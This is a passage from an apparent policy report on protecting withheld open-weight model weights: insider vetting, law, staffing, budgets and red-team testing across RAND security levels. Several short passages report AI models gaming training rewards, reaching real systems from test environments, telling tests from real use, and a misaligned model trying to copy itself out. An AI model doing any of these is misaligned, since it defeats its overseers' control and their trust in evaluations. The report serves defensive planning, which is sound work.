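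At SL4, one programme covers everyone who can use the company's network or code, and follows the policy US agencies apply to staff who handle classified information. A second covers people with direct access to the weights, and follows the Personnel Reliability Program, the US military's scheme for people who work with nuclear weapons. This second programme includes some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. The developer also occasionally tests employees' integrity and runs some monitoring systems that most of them cannot see.

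Two further SL4 measures concern investors and senior managers. The developer vets its investors and others with influence over it, and RAND recommends following US government guidelines on foreign ownership and control. At an open-weight laboratory, the vetting should include anyone who donates computing power, since a donor could ask for early access in return. Staff also need to know whom to tell outside the company, such as the FBI, if they suspect a senior manager.

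At SL5, nobody may work with the system alone, however senior or well vetted. Senior managers and people who handle sensitive material get bodyguards and counterintelligence support, which makes them harder to threaten. RAND doesn't extend this protection to their relatives, although its account of extortion includes threats to family. A company could do little about such threats to employees' parents in another country.

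### The SL5 Standard's private clearances

Thiergart and colleagues propose five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, as a private substitute for government security clearances. The developer assigns every job a level based on how close it is to the protected models and the systems that guard them, and reviews the level each year. SenL-1 covers ordinary access to the company's systems, and SenL-5 covers custodians of the weights.

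| Level | Vetting and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Written disclosure of background, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same disclosure, closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees as well | Giving notice of travel, accepting two-person approval |
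| SenL-5 | The same interviews, intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the company |

The written disclosure is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form that Americans fill in to apply for a security clearance. The developer can check it only against sources that a private company may lawfully use. The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if someone changes jobs or monitoring reveals a problem. RAND already asks for screening every six months at SL3, so a developer that follows RAND's benchmark has no reason to screen less often when it moves up to SL5.

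People at SenL-5 may enter the secure rooms unescorted, but everyone else, including vendors and SenL-4 staff, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout. At least two authorised people must be in the rooms at all times. The most sensitive operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian. The system can enforce this by splitting a key between them so that neither half works alone. The rule builds on a US government control under which organisations should consider rotating the duty, which makes it harder for two people to conspire.

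Restrictions after employment matter because a former custodian still knows how the defences work and which colleagues might be open to persuasion. The draft leaves the details of these restrictions to a separate document. California courts generally refuse to enforce bans on joining a rival, so a laboratory there would have to rely mainly on confidentiality obligations.

Thiergart and colleagues describe their scheme as the closest a private company can feasibly come to government clearances, and they doubt that it is enough. A company can look for debts, convictions and false claims on a CV, but a state that plants a candidate will choose someone without them. An intelligence agency is more likely to have the evidence that would expose such a person. The draft suggests getting official help through contracts that involve classified work, arrangements to share information, and new legislation.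 Nevo's proposed national programme would also address personnel security.

### Evidence on whether screening works

RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking information or other resources between 1985 and 2017. According to RAND, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of the cases. RAND uses this to argue for training staff to report what they see.

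The figure gives some support to a reporting programme, but it also implies that in more than 60 per cent of cases there is no sign that anyone noticed anything. It covers only people the authorities caught and convicted. It also doesn't show how often honest employees behave the same way, which determines how useful a report is.

Suppose one employee in a company of 200 is a thief, and colleagues notice warning signs in 40 per cent of thieves and 10 per cent of honest staff. The programme would flag an average of 20 honest people and 0.4 thieves, so about one report in 50 would be correct. The 10 per cent is invented, but any realistic figure gives a similar result because thieves are so rare. A report can justify a conversation, a look at the logs or a temporary pause in access, but it isn't enough to dismiss someone.

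The evidence on other measures is thinner. RAND says it is unclear how well integrity tests predict behaviour, though at least some kinds deter misconduct. Thiergart and colleagues build on a US control on insider threats, which cites "compelling evidence" that continuing resentment and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. A manager may notice these more readily than monitoring software.

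Government vetting fails too, even though it draws on records that no company can see. Montes had a clearance and worked inside US intelligence while she spied for Cuba. Robert Hanssen was a cleared FBI agent, and RAND quotes the bureau as calling him the most damaging spy in its history. A developer should assume that its own vetting will sometimes fail, and arrange access so that no employee can take the weights alone.

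### What the law allows

In the United States, companies may generally check backgrounds and monitor their own systems, but state laws add conditions. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article in the online journal Just Security, discusses the one that matters most to laboratories in California. An employer there that commissions an investigative report on someone from an outside firm must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get the person's written permission, and let them request a copy. These rules suit ordinary recruitment but not counterintelligence, because a spy could learn from the report what the company suspects. Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring in California and Illinois as an unsolved problem for a similar reason.

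Just Security proposes two remedies. Federal agencies could do the sensitive checks, keep the findings to themselves and give the company only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 already says agencies may offer AI companies help with vetting. Alternatively, Congress could override the state procedures for a narrow set of AI jobs.

Anti-discrimination law bars most American employers from preferring citizens to permanent residents or refugees unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. But export law may require a company to keep some foreign employees away from certain work, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Export rules generally don't cover technology that anyone can download, so an open-weight laboratory may never have had to consider them, but they may apply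 once it withholds a model.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the order on 30 June, but it could issue a similar one to a developer that withholds a model, with as little warning.

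Just Security recommends that laboratories adopt technology control plans. Defence and semiconductor companies have long used these documents to set out who may see controlled technology and on what terms. Laboratories could model their screening on a US rule for military technology, which screens for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing business ties or dealings with government agents, and does not treat nationality alone as a bar. For the most sensitive jobs, a laboratory could borrow the government's adjudicative guidelines, which *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes as the criteria for deciding who is eligible for a clearance. These guidelines cover matters such as foreign influence and financial weakness.

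Some jobs would still need an export licence. Each application covers one person, who has to stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. There are exceptions for nationals of partner countries, but not for nationals of China, the largest source of elite AI researchers trained abroad.

European law gives a company less freedom to investigate its staff. The General Data Protection Regulation allows employers to process criminal records only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. In France, where Mistral has its headquarters, the Labour Code prohibits discrimination based on national origin and requires that questions to applicants have a direct and necessary link to the job. Employers must also tell staff about monitoring in advance, consult the works council and keep the measures proportionate. The hidden monitoring that RAND recommends at SL4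 would therefore be difficult in France, though a company might disclose that a system exists without explaining how it detects theft.

France offers a form of state vetting. Under its scheme for protecting the nation's scientific and technical potential, public and private laboratories can have restricted zones, and a ministry reviews each person who wants to work in one. This might give a French developer part of what Thiergart and colleagues think private vetting lacks.

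China's Labour Contract Law lets employers ask for basic information directly related to the job. The Personal Information Protection Law lets them process the personal data they need to manage staff, with stricter conditions for sensitive data such as bank accounts and location. The Employment Promotion Law's ban on discrimination names ethnicity, race, sex and religion but not nationality. A Chinese developer can screen for foreign agents but not for agents of its own state, because the National Intelligence Law obliges citizens and organisations to assist the country's intelligence work.

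### Fitting the rules to an open laboratory

A typical open-weight laboratory works with many outside collaborators, and its researchers build their careers on what they publish. Most of this collaboration and publishing can continue because the restrictions apply to only one model. The difficulty is with people who would normally have seen that model.

A professor who helps test models as an academic collaborator is a third party, and SL4 never allows third parties access to the weights or the protected setup. She can send her test questions to employees, who run them and return any results the developer is willing to share. If she needs to work with the model itself, the developer has to hire her and vet her like any other employee, and should also ask who funds her university laboratory.

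**Outside contributors.** Volunteers can keep improving the developer's published software. The developer should copy their changes into the withheld model's systems only after its own staff have reviewed them, and no outsider should have an account on those systems. A volunteer who has contributed good code for two years may still be working for an attacker.

**International staff and offices.** Background checks rely on records whose quality and availability vary between countries. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen non-US citizens and staff in offices abroad to an equivalent standard. A developer could interview more referees when it can't get the records, or limit access to one office.

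**Publication.** If papers lead to promotion, researchers who work on a withheld model will fall behind colleagues who don't. They may leave or come to resent the decision to withhold, and either is bad for security. The developer can count internal reports towards promotion, as many industrial laboratories do for secret work. It can also let these researchers test their methods on the published base model and publish the results. A security reviewer should read the papers first, since details of how the company protects its weights are sensitive under SL4.

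Staff also need a legitimate way to argue against withholding the model. A developer could explain its reasons to everyone, show the test results to those cleared to see them, and set a date for reviewing the decision. Employees who expect a fair hearing at that review have less reason to leak the weights beforehand, and are harder for someone posing as a transparency campaigner to recruit.

### Who keeps access in a laboratory of 200

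Suppose a laboratory with 200 employees withholds a model at SL3 because it would help novices to make a known biological weapon. Before the hold, all 140 of its engineers and researchers could read the weights. RAND's caps on each kind of access would let it keep a large share of them, but RAND also requires each person to have a concrete need. Going through the roles on that basis might give this result:

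| Role | People | Keep access | What they can do, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and executives | 6 | 0 | They approve copies but have no need to make them |
| Security staff | 24 | 2 | Make copies, together with an engineer |
| Cluster and storage engineers | 20 | 4 | Make copies and maintain the servers |
| Researchers who trained the base model | 35 | 0 | Their work on this model is finished |
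| Researchers who do later training | 30 | 4 | Run their own code with capped output, to try to remove the dangerous ability |
| Safety testers and interpretability researchers | 20 | 14 | Ten put questions to the model, four study its internals in the isolated room |
| Product and release engineers | 35 | 0 | The laboratory has no release to prepare |
| Legal, personnel, finance and office staff | 30 | 0 | No need |
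| **Total** | **200** | **24** | |

Fourteen of the 24 people with access can copy the weights or run code that reads them. The other ten are testers who only ask the model questions. They can't readily take the weights, but they can get dangerous answers, so they need vetting. The developer should also log their questions and the model's replies, as Just Security recommends for internal models.

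The founders may object most to losing access, since they could always open any file in the company and may take the change as an insult. But they are the most visible targets for bribes or threats, and they can put pressure on everyone else, so the system should refuse their requests as it would anyone else's. Staff with keys need someone outside the management line to whom they can report a founder who insists on an exception.

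The half-yearly screening has to cover more people than the access list, because RAND's rule also applies to anyone who can change the systems that protect the weights. Adding the other 22 security staff and 16 cluster engineers brings the total to 62 people, or 124 screenings a year. If the laboratory later moves to SL4, the general insider programme will cover nearly all 200 people, and the stricter one will cover at least the 14.

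Cutting the number of people with access probably reduces the risk of theft more than better vetting would. If, for illustration, each person independently has a 1 in 200 chance of helping a thief in any given year, the chance that at least one of 140 people does so is about 50 per cent. Vetting that halved each person's risk would lower this to about 30 per cent, while cutting the list to 14 people without any vetting would lower it to about 7 per cent. Requiring two people to make each copy reduces the risk further, unless the two are friends or someone is threatening them both.

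The list should not be too short, because if only two people could make copies, one illness would stop the work and an attacker would know exactly whom to approach. Six people can form 15 different pairs, which is enough to rotate the duty and cover holidays. An American laboratory should also check that every task could continue if an order like the one to Anthropic suddenly excluded its foreign staff.

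One of the four interpretability researchers might have parents in a country whose security service is known to threaten the relatives of people abroad. Her loyalty isn't in doubt, but she could be forced to choose between her parents' safety and the security of the weights, and no employer can protect her from that. The laboratory could offer her a job at the same pay as a tester who can only query the model. This protects the weights and may also protect her parents, because an attacker would gain much less by threatening them. She should take part in the decision, and a citizen with family in the same country should get the same offer.

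AI agents also belong on the list. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider if it tries to copy itself out, but version 0.1 of their draft has no measures specific to this threat. Background checks are useless against it, but the laboratory can at least make sure that an agent doesn't inherit the access of the employee who started it.

### Fairness, recruitment and morale

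Even careful vetting is unfair to some people, because debts or relatives abroad can count against someone who has done nothing wrong. A developer can reduce the harm by writing down its criteria, allowing appeals, and letting people who lose access keep their pay and rank. It can't remove the harm entirely, because attackers do exploit debts and family ties.

A ban on foreigners would be less fair than screening and would not work well, because it would miss citizens who secretly work for a foreign government, as the Americans Montes and Hanssen did. Screening for contacts, debts and pressure applies to citizens too, and it looks for the things an attacker would use, which nationality indicates only roughly at best.

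Such a ban would also make recruiting harder. Just Security cites an estimate that in July 2023 roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States had been born or educated abroad, and warns that hostile rules would push such people towards China. This is a strong argument against rules for a whole company or country, but a weaker one against careful vetting for one withheld model, which in the example would leave most of the company's researchers doing the same work as before. At SL4, monitoring extends to everyone on the company's network, which gives researchers with other offers more reason to leave.

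At a laboratory whose staff are used to trust and openness, close monitoring could create the resentment it is supposed to detect. The developer can reduce that risk by monitoring the systems around the weights more closely than people's private lives, and by telling staff what it records and who can read the records. It should also let anyone give up access without explaining why. A custodian who has fallen into debt or begun to doubt the decision to withhold the model can then step back before either becomes a security problem.

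## What the levels cost in money, staff and time

RAND gives no price for any of its security levels. It says only that cost and effort rise significantly from level to level, and that at SL4 a developer should spend a "nonnegligible portion" of its annual budget on information security. The totals below are therefore estimates. They use RAND's staffing minimums and the US government's prices for vetting, but the figures for pay, machines, construction and outside testing are illustrative round numbers that a developer should replace with its own quotes.

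### How many security staff

At SL1 the security team may be a single person. SL2 needs a qualified team on call day and night, which can be an outside firm. At SL3, RAND asks for at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the organisation's headcount, whichever is larger, and at least one must have first-hand experience of dealing with attackers as skilled as those of a capable state. SL4 takes about 100 people. At least ten need that experience, in attack as well as defence, and a "significant number" must be able to find unknown flaws in software used worldwide.

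RAND doesn't explain its minimum of two dozen people, but shift work probably accounts for much of it. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one desk staffed at all times takes about five people once holidays and training are included. Keeping two analysts on duty around the clock would therefore take about ten of the 24, and a small company facing the same attackers as a large one would need just as many on duty.

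The minimum therefore weighs most heavily on small developers. The 5 per cent rule only overtakes it at 480 employees:

| | Laboratory of 200 | Company of 1,000 | Technology giant, 3,000 people counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 24 (12%) | 50 (5%) | 150 (5%) |
| SL4 | 100 (50%) | 100 (10%) | 150 (5%) |

A laboratory of 200 can't turn half its staff into security specialists, so it would have to hire. If it already has 24 specialists and hires 76 more, it would have 276 staff, 36 per cent of them in security.

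The last column needs explaining, because a company such as Meta has tens of thousands of employees, most of whom have nothing to do with AI. Applied literally to a workforce of 70,000, the 5 per cent rule would mean 3,500 security staff. RAND wrote the rule for AI organisations and doesn't say how to apply it to a conglomerate. A sensible reading is to count everyone whose account or computer an attacker could use to reach the weights. That is nearly everyone if the withheld model is on the same network as the advertising business. Cutting the model off from that network might reduce the count to 3,000 people, which would mean 150 security staff.

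Under this reading, a company may leave out people who should be included, such as those who reset passwords, run the data centres and maintain the door locks. Specialists who protect social media accounts from fraud may count towards the company's 3,500, but they add little to the protection of the weights.

### What vetting costs

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which investigates people's backgrounds for the US government, publishes the rates it charges federal agencies. *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs*, an article by the job site ClearedJobs.Net, lists the fiscal 2026 rates as $5,890 for a Tier 5 investigation, which is needed for a Top Secret clearance, and $455 for Tier 3, which is for Secret. DCSA has kept its rates for initial vetting the same for fiscal 2027. Continuous vetting, which checks records automatically between investigations, costs $91.80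 per person per year, according to DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources*.

A private company can't simply order these investigations, and a commercial screening firm can't search all the same records, but the rates are a useful guide to the cost of careful screening. The 200-person laboratory in the previous section had to screen 62 people twice a year at SL3. Those 124 screenings would cost about $56,000 a year at the Tier 3 rate and $730,000 at the Tier 5 rate. The true cost is probably nearer the lower figure, since a repeat screening needn't start from scratch.

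Waiting for a clearance costs an employer more than the investigation fee. *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company*, another ClearedJobs.Net article, warns that employers who budget only for the investigation overlook the wait, the recurring checks and the overhead of running an approved facility. Top Secret investigations averaged 57 days in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, down from 163 days three quarters earlier. But vetting for high-risk posts still took an average of 205 days from start to finish when the government last reported it, against a target of 75. All these averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases.

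An engineer who costs $250,000 to $500,000 a year and does no work during a 205-day wait for clearance costs the employer $140,000 to $280,000 over that period, at least 24 times the Tier 5 fee. Thiergart considers American clearances too slow for the AI industry. A developer with a published base model can at least have new recruits work on that model while they wait.

### A first-year budget

Some costs depend on the model more than on the size of the company. Suppose each developer keeps the withheld model on 80 AI chips, which is enough for testing and light further training but not for training a large model from scratch. These are the assumed costs in millions of dollars:

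| Item | SL3 | SL4 | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 2.1–4.2 | 4–6 | At SL3, rented at $3 to $6 per chip per hour, the upper price being for an isolated cloud region. At SL4, ten servers bought for $400,000 to $600,000 each |
| Secure room | none | 2–6 | 200 square metres at $10,000 to $30,000 per square metre |
| Guards | 0.4–0.6 | 1.6–2.4 | One post at SL3 and four at SL4, each needing five guards at $80,000 to $120,000 |
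| Interfaces and secure software | 1.3–5 | 5–20 | 5 to 10 engineers for a year at SL3, 20 to 40 at SL4, in addition to the security team |
| Outside team hired to attack the system | 1–3 | 3–8 | A yearly contract |
| **Total** | **4.8–12.8** | **15.6–42.4** | |

The security team adds $250,000 to $500,000 per person for pay, benefits and equipment. At SL4, the estimate assumes that twenty of the team cost twice as much, because people who have fought state attackers or can find unknown flaws in major software are scarce. The cost of screening is calculated at the two government rates, twice a year, for everyone who can reach the weights or change the systems around them. This covers 62 people in the laboratory at SL3 and 138 at SL4, an assumed 150 and 200 in the company, and 400 in the giant at both levels.

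| First year, $ million | Laboratory of 200 | Company of 1,000 | Technology giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: security team | 6–12 | 12.5–25 | 37.5–75 |
| SL3: screening | 0.1–0.7 | 0.1–1.8 | 0.4–4.7 |
| SL3: costs from the table above | 4.8–12.8 | 4.8–12.8 | 4.8–12.8 |
| **SL3: total** | **11–26** | **17–40** | **43–93** |
| SL4: security team | 30–60 | 30–60 | 42.5–85 |
| SL4: screening | 0.1–1.6 | 0.2–2.4 | 0.4–4.7 |
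| SL4: costs from the table above | 15.6–42.4 | 15.6–42.4 | 15.6–42.4 |
| **SL4: total** | **46–104** | **46–105** | **58–132** |

The laboratory and the company five times its size would pay almost the same for SL4. If each of the laboratory's 200 employees costs as much as a member of its security staff, its payroll is $50 million to $100 million. SL3 would then cost about a quarter as much as the payroll, and SL4 about as much as the entire payroll. A small laboratory could fund SL3 if it had to, but it would need a sponsor for SL4.

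These figures are totals, and a developer that already has some of the protection would spend less. The giant probably already employs most of the 150 people it would need, so its extra spending for SL4 might be little more than the room, the machines and the engineering. The laboratory has fewer people to reassign.

Pay affects the totals more than any other assumption. If the secure room cost three times the upper estimate, the laboratory's SL4 total would rise by $12 million, while halving pay throughout would save at least $17 million. A developer in a country with lower salaries could spend much less than the table shows, provided it could find the specialists there.

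The slowdown from confidential computing hardly affects these budgets. If encrypting everything outside the chip made the model 10 per cent slower, the developer would need about nine more chips, or roughly one more server, to do the same work. A company serving the public from 10,000 chips would need another 1,100, at a cost of $56 million to $83 million. This is one of the few ways in which a withheld model is much cheaper to protect than a commercial one.

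The second year costs less because the developer has already paid for the room, the machines and most of the software. It would still have to pay the staff, so SL4 would cost $35 million to $72 million a year. Withholding a model for three years would cost $115 million to $248 million, more than the $78 million estimate RAND cites for training GPT-4.

An SL4 room also limits what the developer can do. Training on 1,000 chips inside the protected setup instead of 80 would require a far larger room and $50 million to $75 million for the servers alone.

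Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars and require the involvement of several government agencies. That estimate is for data centres that can train frontier models. An isolated room for one model should cost much less, but RAND's SL5 requirements include equipment that nobody yet sells. Thiergart suggests that governments could reward companies for reaching SL4 or SL5 with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. Neither would help a 200-person laboratory much, because its largest cost is salaries.

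### Does the spending make sense against a state?

On RAND's scale, a standard operation by a leading state has a budget of up to $10 million. The laboratory would spend more than three times that each year to stop it, and the state can try again. Attackers can also buy unknown software flaws, which RAND found priced at $10,000 to $2.5 million each, and a flaw that works against one target often works against others.

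This comparison undervalues SL4 because it leaves out the harm a stolen model could do, nearly all of which would fall on people other than the developer. If a theft would make a pandemic even slightly more likely, spending $100 million to prevent it would be worthwhile for the world but would ruin a small developer. That is a good reason for others to share the cost rather than expect the developer to bear it alone.

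### Costs that no one sends a bill for

RAND's security requirements would slow research. At SL3, staff must install critical security updates on their own devices within two days or lose access. At SL4, anyone with sensitive access works on a stripped-down machine, such as a Chromebook, that runs only approved programs, and phones are kept off the network. RAND also requires that the security team be able to veto changes to products and working conditions, a power it calls "unreasonable" (the quotation marks are RAND's).

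In the example laboratory, 18 researchers and testers work with the withheld model at SL3. If the controls take up 30 per cent of their time, the laboratory loses 5.4 years of work annually, worth $1.4 million to $2.7 million in pay. If the new rules at SL4 also slowed all 85 of its researchers by 10 per cent, it would lose 8.5 years of work, worth $2.1 million to $4.3 million. Both percentages are guesses, and pay understates the loss if the laboratory falls behind its rivals as a result.

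The guess for SL4 depends on how much of the laboratory the restrictions cover. A laboratory can avoid slowing down most of its researchers by keeping the withheld model on separate machines instead of hardening its whole network, which would slow everyone down.

A developer that withholds a model loses much of the free work that volunteers do on open-weight models, such as adapting them to new hardware, reporting faults and publishing studies of how they behave. It has to pay its own staff to do this work or go without. Fewer outside experts will look for dangers in the model too, which matters because the developer is withholding it based on its own tests. An estimate of these losses in money would not mean much.

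Moving engineers to security delays the release of other products. If a new model would bring in $2 million a month from hosting and support, a three-month delay costs $6 million. The withheld model earns nothing from public use, so the developer has to fund its protection from other sources.

In early April 2026, Anthropic began to prioritise hardening its defences over other work, including research where necessary. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), says the company redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers also rotated out of model training, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

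If the 150 engineers spent three months on this at the pay assumed above, their time cost $9 million to $19 million. The researchers' time and the features that customers didn't get would add to that. By this estimate, Anthropic spent roughly as much in those three months as the laboratory of 200 would need for its whole first year at SL3, though Anthropic is a closed developer with a large commercial business, and its aims went well beyond guarding weights.

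The effort was expensive, but Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Its models gained access to real computer systems while running in third-party test environments.

A smaller laboratory can copy the method. The example laboratory has 35 product and release engineers, and with one model withheld, some of them have no release to prepare. They could track down copies, write the permitted interfaces and replace old software. They couldn't do the work of the ten people with experience of state attackers. Such people mostly come from intelligence agencies, the armed forces and a few specialist firms, and a laboratory can't get them quickly with money alone.

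### What to start first

The measures take very different lengths of time. Some of these periods come from real cases, and the rest are estimates:

| Time needed | Measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Days to weeks | Stop automatic publishing, remove stray copies, shorten the access list | Estimate |
| 2 to 3 months | Block outgoing traffic by default, retire old systems, tighten the isolation of running programs | Anthropic's effort, which included these |
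| 2 to 7 months | Investigate the backgrounds of people in sensitive jobs | US government vetting times |
| 6 to 12 months | Hire a team of 24, build permitted interfaces, have outsiders attack the system | Estimate |
| 1 to 2 years | Build an SL4 room, hire 100 people, make the software secure enough to run there | Estimate |
| Several years | Build an SL5 facility, get chips with the necessary security features | Thiergart and colleagues |

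The quickest measures are also the cheapest. Five engineers working for four weeks to find and remove copies of the weights would cost less than $200,000. Cutting the access list costs almost nothing, though it will cause some bad feeling. A laboratory that can't afford SL3 should still do both, because they close the easiest routes to the weights even though they don't achieve SL3.

A developer that needs SL4 has to start building the room and recruiting staff when it starts searching for copies of the weights, or earlier. Securing the software can take just as long. Nevo notes that the code at leading AI laboratories can run to billions of lines, and every part that handles the weights needs checking or replacing.

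Chips are the extreme case because, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, customers have to influence the design years in advance. A laboratory of 200 people buys too few chips to have much say, so it will have to take what larger customers have asked for.

On these estimates, a developer at SL2 that discovers a dangerous ability in its model at the end of training would need about a year to reach SL3 and perhaps two to reach SL4. It could shorten these times by redeploying staff, as Anthropic did, or by moving into a room that someone else has built.

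### If the level is out of reach

A developer that can't reach the right level in time, or can't pay for it, still has a choice besides publishing the model and guarding it badly:

| Alternative | What it saves | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the weights | All the later cost of guarding them | A missed copy, or someone repeating the training |
| Place them with a better-secured host | Most of the cost of the room and the security team | Theft during the move, and dependence on the host and its government |
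| Stop training earlier | The rest of the training and much of the security | The earlier version may be dangerous too |
| Publish a weaker version | Some of the income and goodwill from a release | Users may restore the ability, and the strong version still needs guarding |

**Deletion** gets less attention than it deserves because developers hate to throw away an expensive model. If retraining the model would cost *R* and the probability that the developer will ever want it back is *p*, deletion has an expected cost of *pR*. With *R* at $78 million and *p* at one half, that is $39 million, which is less than the cheapest first year at SL4 but more than a first year at SL3. Holding the model at SL3 for several years could cost more than deleting it. A full comparison would also include the value of what researchers might learn from the model in the meantime. *R* tends to fall as methods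 and chips improve, so deletion becomes more attractive the longer the hold would last.

Even after the weights are gone, the knowledge of how to make the model remains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that it is spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and that a short conversation can be enough to pass some of it on. This matters most when the developer made the dangerous model by lightly training a published one. Retraining is then cheap for the developer and equally cheap for anyone who learns the recipe, so the developer still has to guard the recipe.

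**A better-secured host** could spread its fixed costs among several developers. If five developers shared one SL4 site at the price estimated for the laboratory, each would pay $9 million to $21 million in the first year, about what SL3 would cost the laboratory alone. But the site would hold five models that states want instead of one, and all five might be stolen through a single security failure.

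Choosing a host is awkward because the organisations with the best security are mostly closed AI companies, large cloud providers and governments. A closed company is a competitor, and a government may want the model for itself. The contract should at least say who may run the model, who holds the keys, and what happens to the weights if either party goes bankrupt or changes owner. The host's staff and systems would be protecting the weights, so the developer also needs evidence of the host's security level before transferring them.

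**Stopping training earlier** works only if the danger appears at a recognisable point. Anthropic says it did something similar for a different problem in February 2026, when it noticed Claude Mythos Preview learning to game its training rewards, discarded three days of training, and resumed from a version saved before the behaviour appeared. Undesirable habits may arise that suddenly, but knowledge of biology or programming builds up gradually throughout training, so there may be no safe version shortly before the dangerous one.

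The developer would also have to rely on tests to decide when to stop. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. If the earlier version falls just short of the threshold, anyone who gets it can continue the training, so stopping a little early and then publishing the result would be the worst way to use this option. If the developer keeps the weights private, stopping early gives it time to prepare at a lower level of risk.

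The developer can still give users the release they expected by publishing a weaker version of the model. How safe that is depends on how the developer makes it. If the developer trains the dangerous model to refuse or forget, someone may still be able to recover the ability, and the published file contains most of what a thief would get from the withheld one. A smaller model trained separately, on data without the dangerous material, is safer but costs more. Before publishing either, the developer should try hard to train the ability back in.

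Publishing a weaker version of a model saves nothing on security unless the laboratory also deletes the strong version. For a laboratory of 200 people whose model needs SL4, doing both is probably the most realistic choice, because it could keep releasing open models and would no longer hold one it can't afford to protect.

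## How a level is tested, and what the public record shows of open-weight developers

A developer that has paid for a security level, or that plans to leave its weights with a host, needs to know whether the protection works. RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop, so completing every item on its benchmark doesn't prove that the protection works, and somebody has to test the system by attacking it.

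### Tests at each level

The attackers that RAND wants a developer to hire become more skilled, and start closer to the weights, as the level rises:

| Level | Who attacks | What they try |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | The developer's own security team, at least once a year | Finding flaws in the system |
| SL2 | An accredited outside firm, before the developer treats the system as secure | Breaking in with the developer's permission (a penetration test) |
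| SL3 | An elite, well-funded outside team, alongside continuous tests by the developer's staff | Reaching the weights with the design, the source code and an employee's login; getting past locks and guards |
| SL4 | An outside team with a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services | Getting data out, starting from the server that holds the weights |
| SL5 | All of these, plus a permanent in-house team | Finding unknown flaws in any product that the system depends on |

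The outside team at SL3 can ask for any further access that would let it test another part of the system. Real attackers have similar advantages, since an insider already has a login and a criminal gang has months to work out the design. By giving the team the design, the developer can learn in weeks what a gang would take months to find out.

SL3 also includes an ongoing test, in which the developer keeps a read-only reference copy of all the software that protects the weights and frequently compares it with the software in use. The security team has to find out whether any difference is an intrusion or an honest mistake.

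At SL4 the developer stages automated and manual thefts. In the automated test, it puts a harmless program inside the protected setup that keeps trying to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. If a message ever arrives, the isolation has failed. In the manual test, people sit at the server, look for inventive ways to get data out, and close each one they find. Both tests assume that an attacker is already inside, so they can check the isolation without anyone first having to break in.

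An open-weight developer has an advantage here because it can use its published base model as the target. The file has the same size and format as the withheld model, and nobody is harmed if the testers get it out. The developer should also give the testers a release engineer's account and ask them to try to post the file on a model hub. RAND doesn't list this test, but one of the likelier ways for a withheld model to leak is through a leftover release tool.

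### Testing the layers separately

The independent security layers that RAND requires (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5) need their own tests. Suppose a laboratory at SL3 relies on a permitted interface and a capped connection. In one test, the outside team gets full control of the interface server and tries to move the file past the cap. In another, the laboratory lifts the cap and the team tries to get the file out through the interface. RAND counts a failure of either layer as a failure of the whole system, even if the other layer would have stopped the theft.

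This rule is strict because extra layers only help if they are really independent. If each layer alone lets through one attack in ten, two independent layers let through one in a hundred and four let through one in ten thousand. Now suppose that one administrator can switch off every layer, and that 2 per cent of attackers manage to take over that administrator's account:

| Layers | Attacks that succeed if the layers are independent | Attacks that succeed if one account controls them all |
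|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 2.0% |

In this example, going from four layers to eight achieves nothing, while removing the administrator's power over one of two layers would do more than adding six more. Testers should therefore look for anything the layers share, such as an account, supplier, piece of software or member of staff.

### What a passed test proves

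One successful attack on a modest budget refutes a claimed security level, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the developer meets that level, because even an attack with a 50% chance of success will fail half the time.

RAND's lowest feasibility score covers attacks with up to a 20 per cent chance of success. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance is below 20 per cent, a developer would need 14 independent attempts that all failed, since 14 is the smallest *n* for which 0.8ⁿ is below 0.05. An operation at OC3 can cost $1 million, so 14 of them would cost up to $14 million, and 14 at OC4 would cost up to $140 million. Developers are unlikely to pay for that, so their confidence has to come partly from the security design and partly from seeing each round of testers find fewer and less serious flaws than the last.

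A test result also applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test, and a new interface or a new administrator can invalidate it. Testing for SL5 is also difficult because no private firm can imitate a thousand attackers working years ahead of public knowledge.

### What outsiders can see

Hosts, governments and the public rarely see a developer's test results, so they have to judge from weaker evidence. From strongest to weakest, it looks like this:

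| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Report of an independent attack on the system that holds the weights | Whether skilled people got through, and how | Companies seldom publish one |
| Confirmed incident | That a protection failed on a certain date | It doesn't reveal later repairs |
| Security certificate | That an outside auditor checked certain controls | It may not cover the machines with the weights |
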